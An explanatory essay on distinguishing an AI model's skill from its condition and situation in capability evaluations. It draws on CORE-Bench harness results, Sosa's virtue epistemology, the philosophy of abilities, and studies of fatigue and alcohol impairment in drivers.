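# Separating an agent's skill from its condition and situation when evaluating AI systems

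## What it means to say that an agent can do something

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. A low score has more than one possible cause. The agent may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but be in no condition to use it, as when a person is drunk or exhausted. The situation may also be unfavorable, with poor light, a missing tool or too little time. The philosopher Ernest Sosa divides ability into these three parts, skill, condition and situation. The division matters in practice for AI models because the same model can score very differently in different setups.

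CORE-Bench, for example, is a set of tasks in which a model has to reproduce the findings of scientific papers. In November 2025, a Princeton group that runs a public leaderboard tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 on the hardest version. A model cannot open files or run programs by itself, so testers place it inside a harness, software that feeds it the task and carries out its actions. The model solved 42.22% of the tasks in a harness called CORE-Agent, according to the leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, and 33.33% in a more general-purpose harness. Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness for programming work. The page *Claude Code* lists a score of 77.78% for that run, at about half the cost of the CORE-Agent run. On 3 December, Sayash Kapoor announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with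 Claude Code)* that the group had checked Carlini's finding and considered the benchmark solved.

The first score alone could be explained in three ways. Claude Opus 4.5 might have been poor at this kind of work (skill). It might have been good at the work but left in a bad state by something in the run, such as many error messages (condition). Or CORE-Agent might have given it worse tools or directions than it needed (situation). The second run is strong evidence against the skill explanation, though not decisive, since a harness might do part of the work itself. The harness cannot have done all of it, because the older Claude Opus 4.1 reached only 42.22% when it also ran in Claude Code. None of the three explanations covers grading errors, which lie outside both the model and its surroundings. The leaderboard's page *CORE-Bench Hard* mentions a few that the group corrected by hand.

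### General and specific, narrow and wide

Part of the difficulty is that the word "can" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, last revised 2025) explains the main distinction with two tennis players. One stands at the service line with a racquet and ball, and nothing prevents her from serving, so she has the specific ability to serve. The other has had the same training but is miles from any court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve, because she has learned how and has done it many times, but she is in no position to do it now. Saying that she "can't serve" would be true in the specific sense and false in the general one.

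Abilities can also be divided into narrow and wide. An agent's narrow abilities depend only on its internal make-up, so two exact duplicates under the same laws of nature share all of them. Its wide abilities depend on its surroundings as well. This distinction differs from the one between general and specific abilities, although some philosophers come close to equating narrow with general and wide with specific. A pianist under anaesthetic has the general ability to play but lacks the narrow ability at that moment, even with a piano in the room, because the obstacle is inside her. Her condition accounts for the difference between what her make-up allows now and what it generally allows.

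An ability can also be both general and wide, meaning that it depends on something outside the agent. *On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) reproduces an exchange in which a doctor is shocked to hear that a patient whose hands have become almost useless can write. Her husband explains that she uses a wand and a specially sensitive keyboard. Kittle treats this as an ordinary case of general ability, since she keeps the ability from day to day. It is also a wide ability, because she would lose it without the keyboard. A language model inside a harness is in much the same position, and there is a real choice between saying that the model can do the task and saying that the model with its equipment can do it.

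General abilities also differ in the range of circumstances they cover. Kittle imagines four people who can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only with music playing. Marvin needs one particular song, Mary needs heavy metal, Marty needs classical music, and Margot can use any music at all. All four have the general ability even while the room is quiet, but all four would fail a test in a quiet room. So saying that somebody can do something always means that they would do it in some set of circumstances, which usually goes unstated. Everybody knows roughly what those circumstances are for tennis (a proper court, decent weather), but there is no such common understanding for AI models, and two evaluators may disagree about what a model can do only because they have different circumstances in mind.

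### Competence and performance

Cognitive science has an older way of separating what an agent knows from what it does. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of the language in concrete situations. He proposed that linguistic theory should describe an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by "grammatically irrelevant" conditions such as memory limitations, distractions, shifts of attention and interest, and errors in applying the knowledge.

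Chomsky usually illustrated the distinction between competence and performance with nested clauses. Most people stumble over a sentence whose subject is "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". Chomsky held that such a sentence is still grammatical, since the rules of English assign it an interpretation just as they do for easier sentences, and that people stumble because holding one unfinished clause inside another overtaxes a limited memory. He therefore treated its grammaticalness as a matter of competence and its low "acceptability" as a matter of performance.

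Chomsky's scheme has only two categories, so performance covers both the tired speaker and the noisy room, which Sosa's division keeps apart. Chomsky also excluded from competence both passing factors, such as distraction, and lasting ones, such as the limits of human memory. A lasting limit in the agent can therefore fall outside competence in his sense without being a condition like drunkenness or fatigue. AI models have lasting limits too, such as the amount of text they can take in at once. Critics in linguistics have complained that performance became a catch-all for whatever the theory of competence could not explain. An evaluator who blames the conditions for every failure of a favoured model runs the same risk.

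Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction between performance and competence without presupposing human knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, while a competent student who panics can perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf argue that language model researchers watch for the first case but tend to overlook the second. The warning seems fair, but their definition of competence depends heavily on which conditions count as ideal. A claim of hidden competence is hard to test unless the evaluator can name the better conditions and show the model succeeding in them.

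Some recent definitions try to do without anything hidden. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, and warns against drawing conclusions from a single failed item, which may come from unstable output, ambiguous wording or a program that misread the answer. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a formula. Let m(M; q, p) be the score of model M on question q with prompt wording p. The capability is present if

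E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ,

that is, if the average score over a chosen range of questions and wordings stays significantly above a baseline τ, and if small changes of wording do not upset it. The paper then separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. The formula is more exact than ordinary talk of ability, but the music problem returns in it. Somebody has to choose the range of wordings, and a model that succeeds only with an unusual one may pass or fail the definition according to that choice.

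### What a running model consists of

The core of a language model is its weights, the numbers that training has fixed. They define a function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in the model's vocabulary as a candidate to come next. The weights stay the same during a run, and by themselves they produce only these scores.

Other software turns the scores into text, and how it does so depends on the inference settings. One common setting is the temperature T. The software gives a token with score z a probability proportional to exp(z/T), so a low temperature concentrates nearly all the probability on the top candidates and a high one spreads it out. The software then uses a sampling rule to pick a token, adds it to the list, and runs the function again on the longer list. Other settings include numerical precision and the number of reasoning tokens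 the model may produce before it has to answer.

The context is the list of tokens that the function reads. It holds the task, the instructions from a developer or user, everything the model has written so far in the run and, in an agent, the results of its actions. The harness runs the commands that the model writes and adds their output to the context as text. When the context reaches its maximum length, the harness drops or summarises parts of it.

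Provisionally, these parts fall under skill, condition and situation as follows.

| Part of the running model | Assigned to | Why one might object |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Skill | Evaluators sometimes train a model further to bring out what it can do, and this changes the weights |
| Inference settings and faults in running the model | Condition | An operator chooses the settings from outside, and an allowance of reasoning resembles the time an examiner gives |
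| Text that has built up in the context during a run | Condition | Instructions sit in the same context and affect the model by the same route |
| Instructions, tools, harness, time and money | Situation | A harness that manages the context also shapes the model's condition |

The objections are serious because a model lacks even the rough border between condition and situation that skin and skull give a person. Where the model ends and the harness begins is partly a matter of convention. The reasoning allowance, for example, is hard to classify. Millière and Rathkopf point to models that fail a problem with a small allowance and solve it with a larger one, and they compare such limits to asking a student to do mathematics without pen and paper. Pen and paper would ordinarily count as part of the situation, but the extra reasoning is the model's own processing, which makes it look more like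 part of its condition.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) instead places a model's competence in the probabilities it assigns to strings of text, and its performance in what it does when prompted. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Hu and Frank in which a model is asked whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence. The model may choose wrongly even though it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. Answering a question about grammar is then an auxiliary demand, something the test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. Across model sizes and datasets, comparing the probabilities directly often gave better results than asking the model. Similarly, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model that cannot answer in the format required by a test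 of whether it can follow another person's false belief may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities.

This method comes close to measuring skill when the ability consists of assigning a higher probability to one string than to another. It needs access to those probabilities, which developers do not always give. It would not have helped much with CORE-Bench, where success takes a long series of actions and no single pair of strings represents the ability to reproduce a paper.

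### Three questions an evaluator may be asking

Which conditions to hold fixed depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a draft guide from the American standards institute NIST in which defining an evaluation's objectives comes before running it. For agents, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government evaluators, lists additional considerations, including the design of the harness and the configuration of the closed-off computer in which the agent acts. Three objectives are common. To distinguish them, this section uses s(M, c) for the success rate of model M under conditions c, where c covers everything except the weights.

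A developer or government that has set a danger threshold, such as one for help with cyberattacks, needs to know the most the model could do. That is the highest value of s(M, c) over all the conditions that a capable misuser could arrange. To estimate it, evaluators hold the weights fixed and try better prompts, better tools, more attempts and more reasoning, a process called elicitation. Any score they obtain this way is a lower bound on that maximum. If reproducing papers were a dangerous ability, the CORE-Agent result would have understated it by more than 35 percentage points, and evaluators could not have detected the error from that result alone.

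A hospital or software firm that plans to use a model wants instead to know s(M, c) for its own c, which consists of the harness it has bought, the instructions its staff will write, and the budget it will pay for. The evaluator should fix those conditions and vary the tasks and users as they will vary in real use. Searching for the best possible prompt would give the wrong answer, because the staff won't be using that prompt. For a firm committed to CORE-Agent, 42% is the relevant figure, and the model's additional skill matters only if the firm is willing to change harness.

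To find out which of two models is better, an evaluator needs to compare s(A, c) with s(B, c) under the same c. Comparing scores from different harnesses can reverse the ranking. On CORE-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.22% in Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.22% in CORE-Agent, but Opus 4.5 scored 77.78% when it was also run in Claude Code. Kapoor cites the lack of head-to-head comparisons with the same benchmark and environment as one reason the group built its leaderboard. Even a common harness may suit one model better than the other, so an evaluator interested in the models' skill might prefer to give each the harness in which it does best.

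It can be unclear what counts as testing people and models under the same conditions. Millière and Rathkopf recount that Lakretz and colleagues found people better than language models at making verbs agree with their subjects across nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the task. To make up for this, he added a few worked examples to the models' prompts. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

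## A skilled driver, drunk, on an icy road: Sosa's three parts of competence

Ernest Sosa came to the subject of ability by asking what a true belief needs to count as knowledge. He compared belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it is competent, and apt if it hits because it is competent. On his view, knowledge is apt belief, so a person knows something when she gets it right through her own competence and not by luck. This definition requires an account of competence, which Sosa worked on over many years, in writings that include the paper *How competence matters in epistemology* (2010) and the book *Judgment and Agency* (2015).

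For Sosa, a competence is a disposition to succeed when one tries. A thing can have a disposition even when nothing is triggering it, as a glass can be fragile for a century without breaking. Competences come in degrees. *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly*, by Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling, gives the example of an archer who hits the bull's-eye with probability 0.5 whenever he aims at it. He may still be a competent archer, because the standard for being reliable enough is specific to archery. A very low success rate would not amount to a competence.

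### The driver

Sosa's own example is driving. In a passage that Carter quotes in *Virtue Epistemology, Enhancement and Control*, Sosa distinguishes three competences, each of which contains the one before. The innermost competence sits in the driver's "brain, nervous system, and body", and he keeps it while asleep or drunk. The inner competence also requires him to be awake, sober and alert. The complete competence requires him to be well situated too, with a suitable road surface, enough light and so on. Sosa calls the skill "seat" (sometimes "skill") and the driver's condition "shape".

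The table follows one man with one car through five states of affairs.

| The driver | Skill | Condition | Situation | "He can drive" (in general) | "He is fit to drive" | "He can drive safely here and now" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asleep in the parked car, dry road | present | missing | present | true | false | false |
| Drunk, dry road | present | missing | present | true | false | false |
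| Sober, icy road | present | present | missing | true | true | false |
| Drunk, icy road | present | missing | missing | true | false | false |
| Sober, dry road | present | present | present | true | true | true |

In the fourth row two parts are missing, so a night's sleep would only move the man up to the third row, where he would be sober but would still slide off the icy road. A bystander who sees the car in the ditch can tell that something was missing, but can tell little about which part it was.

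To find out whether someone has the skill, as Carter explains, one asks how reliably he would drive in proper condition and properly situated. Nobody tests a driver by depriving him of oxygen and putting him on a slick road. Sosa gives no formula, but a little notation makes the structure plainer. Let P(c, e) be the probability that this man, with the skill he has, drives well if he tries to in condition c and situation e. Let R be the set of pairs (c, e) that count as appropriate for driving, and let τ be the rate of success that counts as reliable enough. Then he has the skill if

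P(c, e) ≥ τ for the pairs (c, e) in R,

and he has the complete competence if, besides that, his actual condition and situation form one of the pairs in R.

Sosa selects pairs of conditions and situations, rather than listing good conditions and good situations separately. The middle claim in the table, "he is fit to drive", is therefore incomplete until somebody specifies the road. A slightly tired man may be fit to drive on an empty road in daylight but not on a mountain pass at night. This dependence on the road is hard to see in the examples of drink and sleep, because a man who is asleep is unfit to drive on any road.

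The border between skill and condition is also open to dispute. Buhr and colleagues grant that one might say an archer who always misses when drunk has lost his skill until he is sober. They defend the separate category on the grounds that he only has to sober up to get it back, whereas acquiring the skill took years of training. They add that the relevant structures in his body remain stable and are only temporarily unable to function. These two reasons usually support the same classification, but they can conflict. A man who has not driven for fifteen years may have lost some of the underlying structure and recover it in a week, while a concussion may leave the structure intact and keep him off the road for months. Skill and condition seem to differ by degree, with drunkenness and years of training near opposite ends.

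### Why a hurricane does not count against a driver

Who counts as a competent driver depends on R, the range of circumstances we choose to treat as normal. Almost everybody drives badly in a hurricane, but we don't infer that they lack the skill. *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences* (Gómez Alonso, 2021) explains that a driver meets the minimal threshold for skill by doing well enough within the normal range, and that failures outside it do not count against his skill. A driver who skids in a hurricane can still drive, even though he can't drive safely there and then. If he keeps skidding on dry roads at noon, he lacks the skill as well.

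An agent can be judged by how often he succeeds and by how wide a range of circumstances he succeeds in. A high success rate can hide a narrow range. In an interview by Marshall, in *the virtue epistemologist*, Sosa imagines an archer who shoots only when the target is a foot away. He remarks that her competence would be unimpressive despite her superb record.

Sosa says a community chooses the range through what it cares about. Carter's review of Sosa's textbook *Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a driver who has drunk a gallon of wine and sits in a car under water. Nobody asks how reliable he would be, because no community values good driving in that combination of condition and situation.

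Gómez Alonso denies that this makes competence a matter of convention. He imagines moving a woman with normal eyesight to a world whose atmosphere is so dense that she can identify a medium-sized object only from ten inches away. By local standards she would count as poor at recognising things, although nothing about her has changed. A native of that world who also did well on Earth would have better sight than she has, whichever community was judging. He therefore argues that the threshold for competence depends on people's interests, while the degree of a person's underlying power is a fact about that person. This is convincing when one agent succeeds everywhere the other does and in other places too. It is less convincing when one driver is better on ice and another in city traffic, since ranking them requires deciding how much ice and traffic matter.

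Sosa also restricts how an agent may acquire the parts of competence. Carter discusses a footnote about the cyclist Lance Armstrong, whose condition was drug-induced, and the baseball player Alex Rodriguez, whose skill itself Sosa describes as drug-derived. Both men became more disposed to succeed, but Sosa thinks their dispositions no longer counted as competences. Carter is uncomfortable extending this restriction to thinking. Modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, improves attention and planning in healthy people, and it would be strange to deny that someone who has taken it knows what she then works out. Yet without any restriction, a person would get credit even when the drug was entirely responsible for the success. Carter looks for a middle way by asking whether the thinking responds to reasons and whether the person owns the process that produces it. The modafinil case also shows that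 an agent's condition can raise performance above its usual level as well as lower it.

### Would he succeed if he tried?

Sosa's definition is close to an older and simpler one, which philosophers call the conditional analysis of ability:

S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds in Hume the idea that a person has an ability if they would do the thing if they tried. He described liberty as a power of acting or not acting according to what the will determines. This conditional gives the right result surprisingly often. Most people would raise an arm if they tried, and would not clear a house if they tried to jump over it. But the conditional is sometimes false of people who have the ability and true of people who lack it.

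A gymnast who has drunk too much topples over whenever she tries a handstand. It is false that she would do one if she tried, but her coach would still be right to say that she can do handstands. In Sosa's division, her skill is intact and her condition is bad. The encyclopedia also describes a good golfer who misses an easy putt. It is false of him too that he would succeed if he tried, but he may have been sober and there may have been no wind. Sosa's account covers his case through probability, since a golfer who sinks 95% of such putts will miss one in twenty even with all three parts in place.

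The gymnast's drunkenness is an example of a mask, which stops a disposition from showing without removing it. The standard example is a crystal glass stuffed with styrofoam packaging, which is still fragile even though it would not break if struck. Mark Johnston introduced the term when discussing dispositions, where the simple conditional ("it would break if struck") has the same problem as it does with abilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fara (2008) drew on this parallel to propose that S has the ability to do A in circumstances C if and only if she has the disposition to do A when, in circumstances C, she tries to. On this account, an ability survives a mask because a disposition does. Clarke (2009) objected that if something would stop me from acting, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to me, there is an ordinary sense in which I am unable to act.

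Fara and Clarke both have a point, and Sosa's scheme accommodates both views. The masked agent keeps the skill, as Fara holds, but lacks the complete competence, which is roughly what Clarke cares about. The scheme also distinguishes masks inside the agent, like drink, from masks outside it, like ice, which matters when deciding what to do about them.

Finks, which remove a disposition at the moment it is tested, cause more trouble. C. B. Martin named them, and the usual example is a glass that would turn to steel if it were about to be struck. In Gómez Alonso's version, a sorcerer who is fond of glass hardens it. Similarly, suppose a trained driver is calm until he takes the wheel, and then always panics. As he stands beside the car, he has the skill, he is calm and sober, and the road is dry. He has complete competence if we count the parts at that moment, but not if we ask whether he would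 succeed if he tried.

We can still count the driver as skilled, even if trying to drive would make him panic, by imagining an attempt in which he stays calm. If trying destroyed the skill itself, we would also have to hold the skill fixed. *Need knowing and acting be SSS-Safe?* attributes roughly this condition to Sosa: if the agent made an attempt under certain specified pairs of condition and situation, with the skill held fixed, the agent would succeed. The paper concludes that neither knowledge nor action has to meet it. Even if the condition is sound, it describes how the driver would do without the fink, which here is the panic that trying would trigger. That is enough to support the claim that he can drive in general, but not the claim that he can drive here and now, since he would panic if he tried.

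With a mimic, something other than the disposition produces the success. Gómez Alonso mentions an iron dumbbell that is not fragile but would break if it touched a surface, because a hovering demon would immediately blast it to pieces. Similarly, a learner driver with no skill can take a corner whenever he tries if his instructor steers through dual controls. If the instructor counts as part of the situation, the learner has a very reliable disposition to succeed when he tries. The choice of R, rather than the three parts by themselves, rules him out, because people who want to know whether he can drive leave helpful instructors out of the appropriate situations.

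Sosa gives a version of the problem that no choice of R can solve. A person is about to form a true belief through her own competence, in good condition and well situated. A benign angel, who wants competent people to succeed, steps in and brings about the success himself. All three parts are present and the belief is true, but its truth is not due to her competence. The fault lies in the connection between the competence and the success, so adding parts to the list would not help. So Sosa requires that the success manifest the competence. Buhr and colleagues note that he does not think it is enough for the competence to be among the causes, since a cause can lead to its effect by a lucky, indirect route. His account therefore depends heavily on the notion of manifesting, which is not one of the three parts.

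The remaining case comes from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. Somebody offers a man a bowl of candy that contains small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and he cannot bring himself to touch one. If he chose to take one he would succeed, so the conditional is true, but he is unable to choose it. Sosa's three parts do not help here, since the man's fingers work, he is sober, and the bowl is within reach.

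### Does the complete competence belong to the driver?

Suppose the road freezes while the driver is asleep. He wakes rested and sober as usual, yet on Sosa's wording he lacks a complete competence that he would have had if the night had been mild. A property that a thing can gain or lose without any change in itself is extrinsic. Gómez Alonso cites Jennifer McKitrick's examples of extrinsic dispositions, including a key's power to open a particular lock, which the key would lose if somebody changed the lock. He sides with those who think that genuine dispositions are intrinsic and go wherever their owner goes.

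His main opponent on this point is Millar, who finds it strange to say that someone is exercising her ability to ride a bike without riding one. If that is right, an agent exercises an ability only when she succeeds. Millar holds that a person in bad surroundings keeps the general ability, which he calls the ability simpliciter, and lacks only a fine-grained ability that belongs to favourable surroundings. On this view, the driver can still drive in general on the icy morning but has lost the narrower ability to drive safely.

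Gómez Alonso replies by rejecting two accounts of how the general ability could differ from the fine-grained one. On the first, the general ability is a mere potential to acquire the fine-grained ability once the surroundings improve. But the driver on ice has nothing to acquire; he only has to wait for a thaw. On the second, the general ability relates to the fine-grained one as being coloured relates to being blue. The driver could then keep the general ability while exchanging one fine-grained ability for another, just as a wall can stay coloured when it stops being blue. But a wall that is blue all over is not also red, whereas a many-sided ability includes all its sides at once, even though the agent shows only one at a time.

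On this view, the driver's ability is an ability to drive safely on a suitable road. Without such a road he can't exercise the ability, but he still has it. According to Gómez Alonso, Millar has mistaken an ability that isn't being exercised for one that the driver lacks. Gómez Alonso again uses the example of a glass packed in styrofoam, which is still fragile.

On this reply, the agent keeps the fine-grained ability everywhere, so even the drunk man on the icy road has it, and he can no longer gain or lose completeness. Gómez Alonso accepts this consequence. He holds that a complete competence depends on surroundings for its exercise, not its possession, and that the division into three parts appears only when people single out one result and call it success. That position is coherent, but it revises the driver passage, in which Sosa makes being well situated a requirement of the complete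 competence itself. Watching drivers will not settle the dispute, because Millar and Gómez Alonso can agree about what this driver would do on every road and still disagree about whether he loses an ability on the ice or only the chance to use it.

Gómez Alonso describes and answers a thought experiment by Kallestrup and Pritchard about how surroundings affect knowledge. Two women who know no chemistry are exact duplicates. One lives on Earth, where everything that looks like water is water. The other lives on Twin Earth, where some of what looks like water is a different substance. She is in an area that has only real water, but she could easily have stepped into one that does not. Each woman looks at some water and correctly believes that it is water. Kallestrup and Pritchard hold that the woman on Earth knows this and her twin does not. Since the two have the same competences and have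 used them equally well, the difference must come from where they are. They conclude that knowledge requires both competence and a safe environment, meaning one in which the person could not easily have gone wrong.

Their argument keeps the competences constant, so it does not show that competence itself is extrinsic. It does threaten Sosa's claim that knowledge requires nothing more than success through competence. Pino, in *Competencia, Seguridad y Situación en el Fiabilismo de Virtudes*, answers that the situation part of competence already contains the safety requirement, so adding it again is close to trivial. Gómez Alonso would rather keep safety out. For him, the agent's actual surroundings are what matter, and he doubts that anybody can say in a principled way which near misses count. A demon might have been about to swap the water on Earth too, but refrained on a whim. If near misses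 of every kind destroyed knowledge, the first woman would not know either.

Sosa's basketball example supports the same point. A player scores in a windowless gymnasium, where the electric lights very nearly went out as she threw. Sosa calls the supply of electricity a background condition. It has to hold, but it need not hold securely, and the player need not know that it will. Her luck with the lights doesn't make the shot any worse. For the best kind of shot, though, Sosa requires her to have a competent view of her distance from the basket and of how tired she is. Carter, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, asks why Sosa treats the lights differently from the distance. Sosa answers that earthquakes and power cuts are no concern of an athlete "as such". Carter observes that the values of her community would then seem to be no concern of hers as such either, yet Sosa gives those values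 a part in deciding what counts as a competence.

The driving case is simpler. Imagine two identical drivers on dry roads, one of whom nearly took the turn to a frozen pass. Both can drive safely where they are, and hardly anyone would deny that the second can just because he nearly took that turn. Whatever Twin Earth shows about knowledge, it gives little reason to think that abilities in general depend on not having come close to losing them.

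### Counting successes instead of parts

The main alternative to Sosa's division does without parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified version of the "success view" that Jaster defended in 2020:

An agent has the ability to do A if and only if it does A in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to do A.

The golfer's miss is now one situation among many, so it is compatible with having the ability. The gymnast can do handstands if the relevant situations are those of her ordinary life, when she is mostly sober, but not if they include only situations like the present one. A rare mask or fink lowers the proportion of successes slightly. The driver who panics every time he takes the wheel succeeds in almost none of the relevant situations, unless we treat those in which he panics as irrelevant.

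Whether someone can drive may depend on that declaration. Suppose that a man arrives safely on 99% of his dry trips and 40% of his icy ones, and that the required proportion is 90%. If one relevant trip in ten is icy, his overall rate is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 40% = 93.1%, so he counts as able to drive. If half are icy, the same man's rate falls to 69.5%, so he doesn't. The proportion also presupposes some way of weighting possible situations, since they can't simply be counted. Sosa has the same problem with the choice of R.

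The two accounts are closer than they look, because Sosa also measures a competence over what Gómez Alonso quotes him as calling a "sufficient spread of possible shots". Jaster's formula has the advantage of not requiring anyone to settle the disputed border between skill and condition, or between the agent and the surroundings. Its disadvantage is that it combines factors that call for different remedies. Nobody can tell from a rate of 69.5% whether the man needs lessons, a night's sleep or a gritted road.

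### Where willingness belongs

Sosa considers what happens when an agent tries to act, and Jaster considers what happens when the agent intends to act. Neither formula, as it stands, handles the case of the man who cannot bring himself to touch the red candy. Two other proposals discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy do not handle it either. Donald Davidson replaced trying with having beliefs and desires that would make the action reasonable, but this man cannot have the desire. Mandelkern and colleagues (2017) proposed that S can do A if there is a "practically available" action such that S would do A if S tried it. Choosing the candy is presumably not available to him, but they do not explain availability without relying on the notion of ability.

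The phobia does not fit well under condition, even though it is inside the agent and gets in his way. Drink makes attempts fail, whereas the phobia prevents the man from trying without changing his chances of success if he did try. It may also last for decades, while drink wears off overnight. The phobia does not fit under skill either, because the man picks up small green sweets with the same fingers and so has the skill. Sosa's three parts seem to presuppose a separate ability to try.

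Sosa does address simple unwillingness, which is a different case. In the interview by Marshall, he contrasts a competition archer, who has to shoot when her turn comes, with the huntress Diana, who chooses her shots. Diana can go wrong by taking a shot that is too risky or by passing up one that would have succeeded reliably enough. Sosa holds that the second mistake lowers the quality of her competence by reducing its breadth. By that standard, a driver who would manage a motorway perfectly well but is too timid to join it has a narrower competence than his steering would suggest.

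Unlike the timid driver, a driver who stays at home because he dislikes his passenger is no less competent for it. When Sosa assesses a hunter's decision to shoot or hold back, he sets aside motives from outside the activity, such as the wish to impress someone, and the same should apply to a grudge against a passenger.

Pretended attempts are harder to classify. A man might want to fail his driving test because his family will make him take a delivery job if he passes, so he stalls the engine at every junction. He has the skill, he is sober, and the road is dry, but the examiner sees what she would see with a beginner. His case does not contradict Sosa's definition, which concerns what happens when he tries to drive well, because he has not tried. But the examiner can apply the definition only if she already knows whether he was trying, and she could know everything about his skill, his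 condition and the road without knowing whether he was.

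## Impaired people: how testing and law separate ability from condition

Doctors, traffic police and courts meet real people whose trouble resembles that of Sosa's hypothetical drunk driver on an icy road, and they have to decide what is wrong. They can seldom observe skill or condition directly, so they compare the person's performance with how he did before, or see whether he improves when they change his surroundings or offer him help. Sometimes they also have to find out whether he is trying.

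### Tiredness measured in alcohol

Police can breath-test drivers for alcohol but not for tiredness. Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, used alcohol as a scale for measuring impairment from both. Forty volunteers stayed awake for 28 hours in one session and, in another, drank alcohol every half hour until their blood alcohol reached 0.10%. In both sessions they repeatedly took a computer test of hand-eye coordination, and Dawson and Reid expressed the scores as percentages of performance at the start of the session.

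These percentages make the two kinds of impairment comparable. Let F(h) be the average relative score after h hours awake, and G(a) the average relative score at blood alcohol level a. The alcohol equivalent of h hours awake is the level a for which

G(a) = F(h).

Tewari, Soliz and colleagues (2011), in *Does our sleep debt affect patients' safety?*, report that 17 hours awake corresponded to a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05%, and 24 hours to 0.10%. A person who gets up at 7 a.m. has been awake for 17 hours by midnight.

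The design isolates condition fairly well because it compares volunteers with their own starting level, which largely cancels out differences in skill between them, and keeps the equipment the same. But it does not separate hours awake from time of day. Tewari and colleagues note that people are naturally sleepier between three and seven in the morning, and someone who has been awake for 24 hours has usually just been through those hours.

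The equivalence also depends on the task. *Effects of stimulant drugs on actual and simulated driving* reports that people weaved more when they drove on a real road after a night without sleep. The standard deviation of their lane position increased by 4.2 cm on average. Judging by an earlier study of drunk drivers, that corresponds to a blood alcohol level of about 0.08%. Many drives ended early because the drivers were too tired, so the average may understate the effect.

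In *Sleep Deprivation Does Not Mimic Alcohol Intoxication* (2015), 29 adults drank measured amounts of alcohol, once after a full night's rest and once after at least 24 hours awake. Police officers gave them the usual roadside sobriety tests and counted the signs of impairment, which increased with blood alcohol but not with lack of sleep. A tired person and a drunk person may therefore steer equally badly, while only the drunk one shows it in a sobriety test. A comparison such as "as impaired as at 0.10% blood alcohol" needs to specify the task, because two conditions that impair one task equally can differ in their effect on another.

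A baseline can also mislead if the person was already impaired when it was measured. Tewari and colleagues describe a study by Howard and others that timed how quickly 11 trainee anaesthetists fell asleep during the day. More than ten minutes is normal. They took 4.9 minutes after a 24-hour shift and 6.7 minutes on an ordinary working day, with no night duty in the previous 48 hours. After four nights of sleeping as much as they could, they took 12.0 minutes. Comparing the long shift with the ordinary working day would therefore have shown a loss of 1.8 minutes instead of 7.1.

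### Crash risk and the drink-driving limit

Laboratory scores do not measure how many more crashes drunk drivers have, and sending drunk volunteers into traffic to find out would be unethical. *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (Lacey, Kelley-Baker and colleagues, 2016) instead compared drivers in real crashes in Virginia Beach, Virginia, with drivers who had not crashed. For 20 months, research teams went to crashes and tested the drivers' breath. A week after each crash, a team returned to the same place at the same time of day and tested drivers going in the same direction.

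Among the drivers who had crashed, 95 had a breath alcohol level of at least 0.08 and 3,185 had no alcohol. Among the others, the numbers were 26 and 6,681. The odds ratio is therefore

(95 / 3,185) / (26 / 6,681) ≈ 7.7.

Because crashes are rare, this ratio is roughly how many times more likely a driver at 0.08 or above is to crash than a sober driver. Lacey and colleagues also fitted a curve to estimate the risk at each alcohol level, adjusting for age and gender. The units for breath alcohol are chosen so that the figures match percentages of alcohol in the blood.

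| Breath alcohol (grams per 210 litres) | Crash risk relative to no alcohol |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 2.07 |
| 0.08 | 3.93 |
| 0.10 | 5.64 |
| 0.15 | 12.18 |
| 0.20 or more | 23.29 |

Returning to the same road at the same hour holds most of the situation constant, though the weather may have changed. Skill is harder to control for, because the study compares different people, and age and gender are only rough guides to driving skill. The apparent benefit of a small drink in the first row is not good evidence of an effect of alcohol. Only 55 of the crashed drivers had alcohol levels above zero and below 0.05, and the share of crashed drivers in that range did not differ significantly from the share of other drivers.

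Drivers who give no breath sample are another source of error. *Crash Risk of Alcohol Involved Driving*, an earlier study of 2,871 crashes in California and Florida, used a similar design. It obtained samples from 97.9% of the comparison drivers but only 91.7% of those who had crashed. If the drivers who gave no sample had drunk more than the rest, the raw figures would understate the risk.

A positive drug test does not by itself show that someone is impaired. In Virginia Beach, drivers who tested positive for THC, the active ingredient of marijuana, had 1.25 times the crash risk of drug-free drivers before adjustment. After adjustment for age, gender, ethnicity and alcohol, the figure was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.22). Lacey and colleagues note that THC stays in the body long after its effects have worn off, so some of these drivers were probably fit to drive. They also warn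 against taking the result as proof that driving after drug use is safe.

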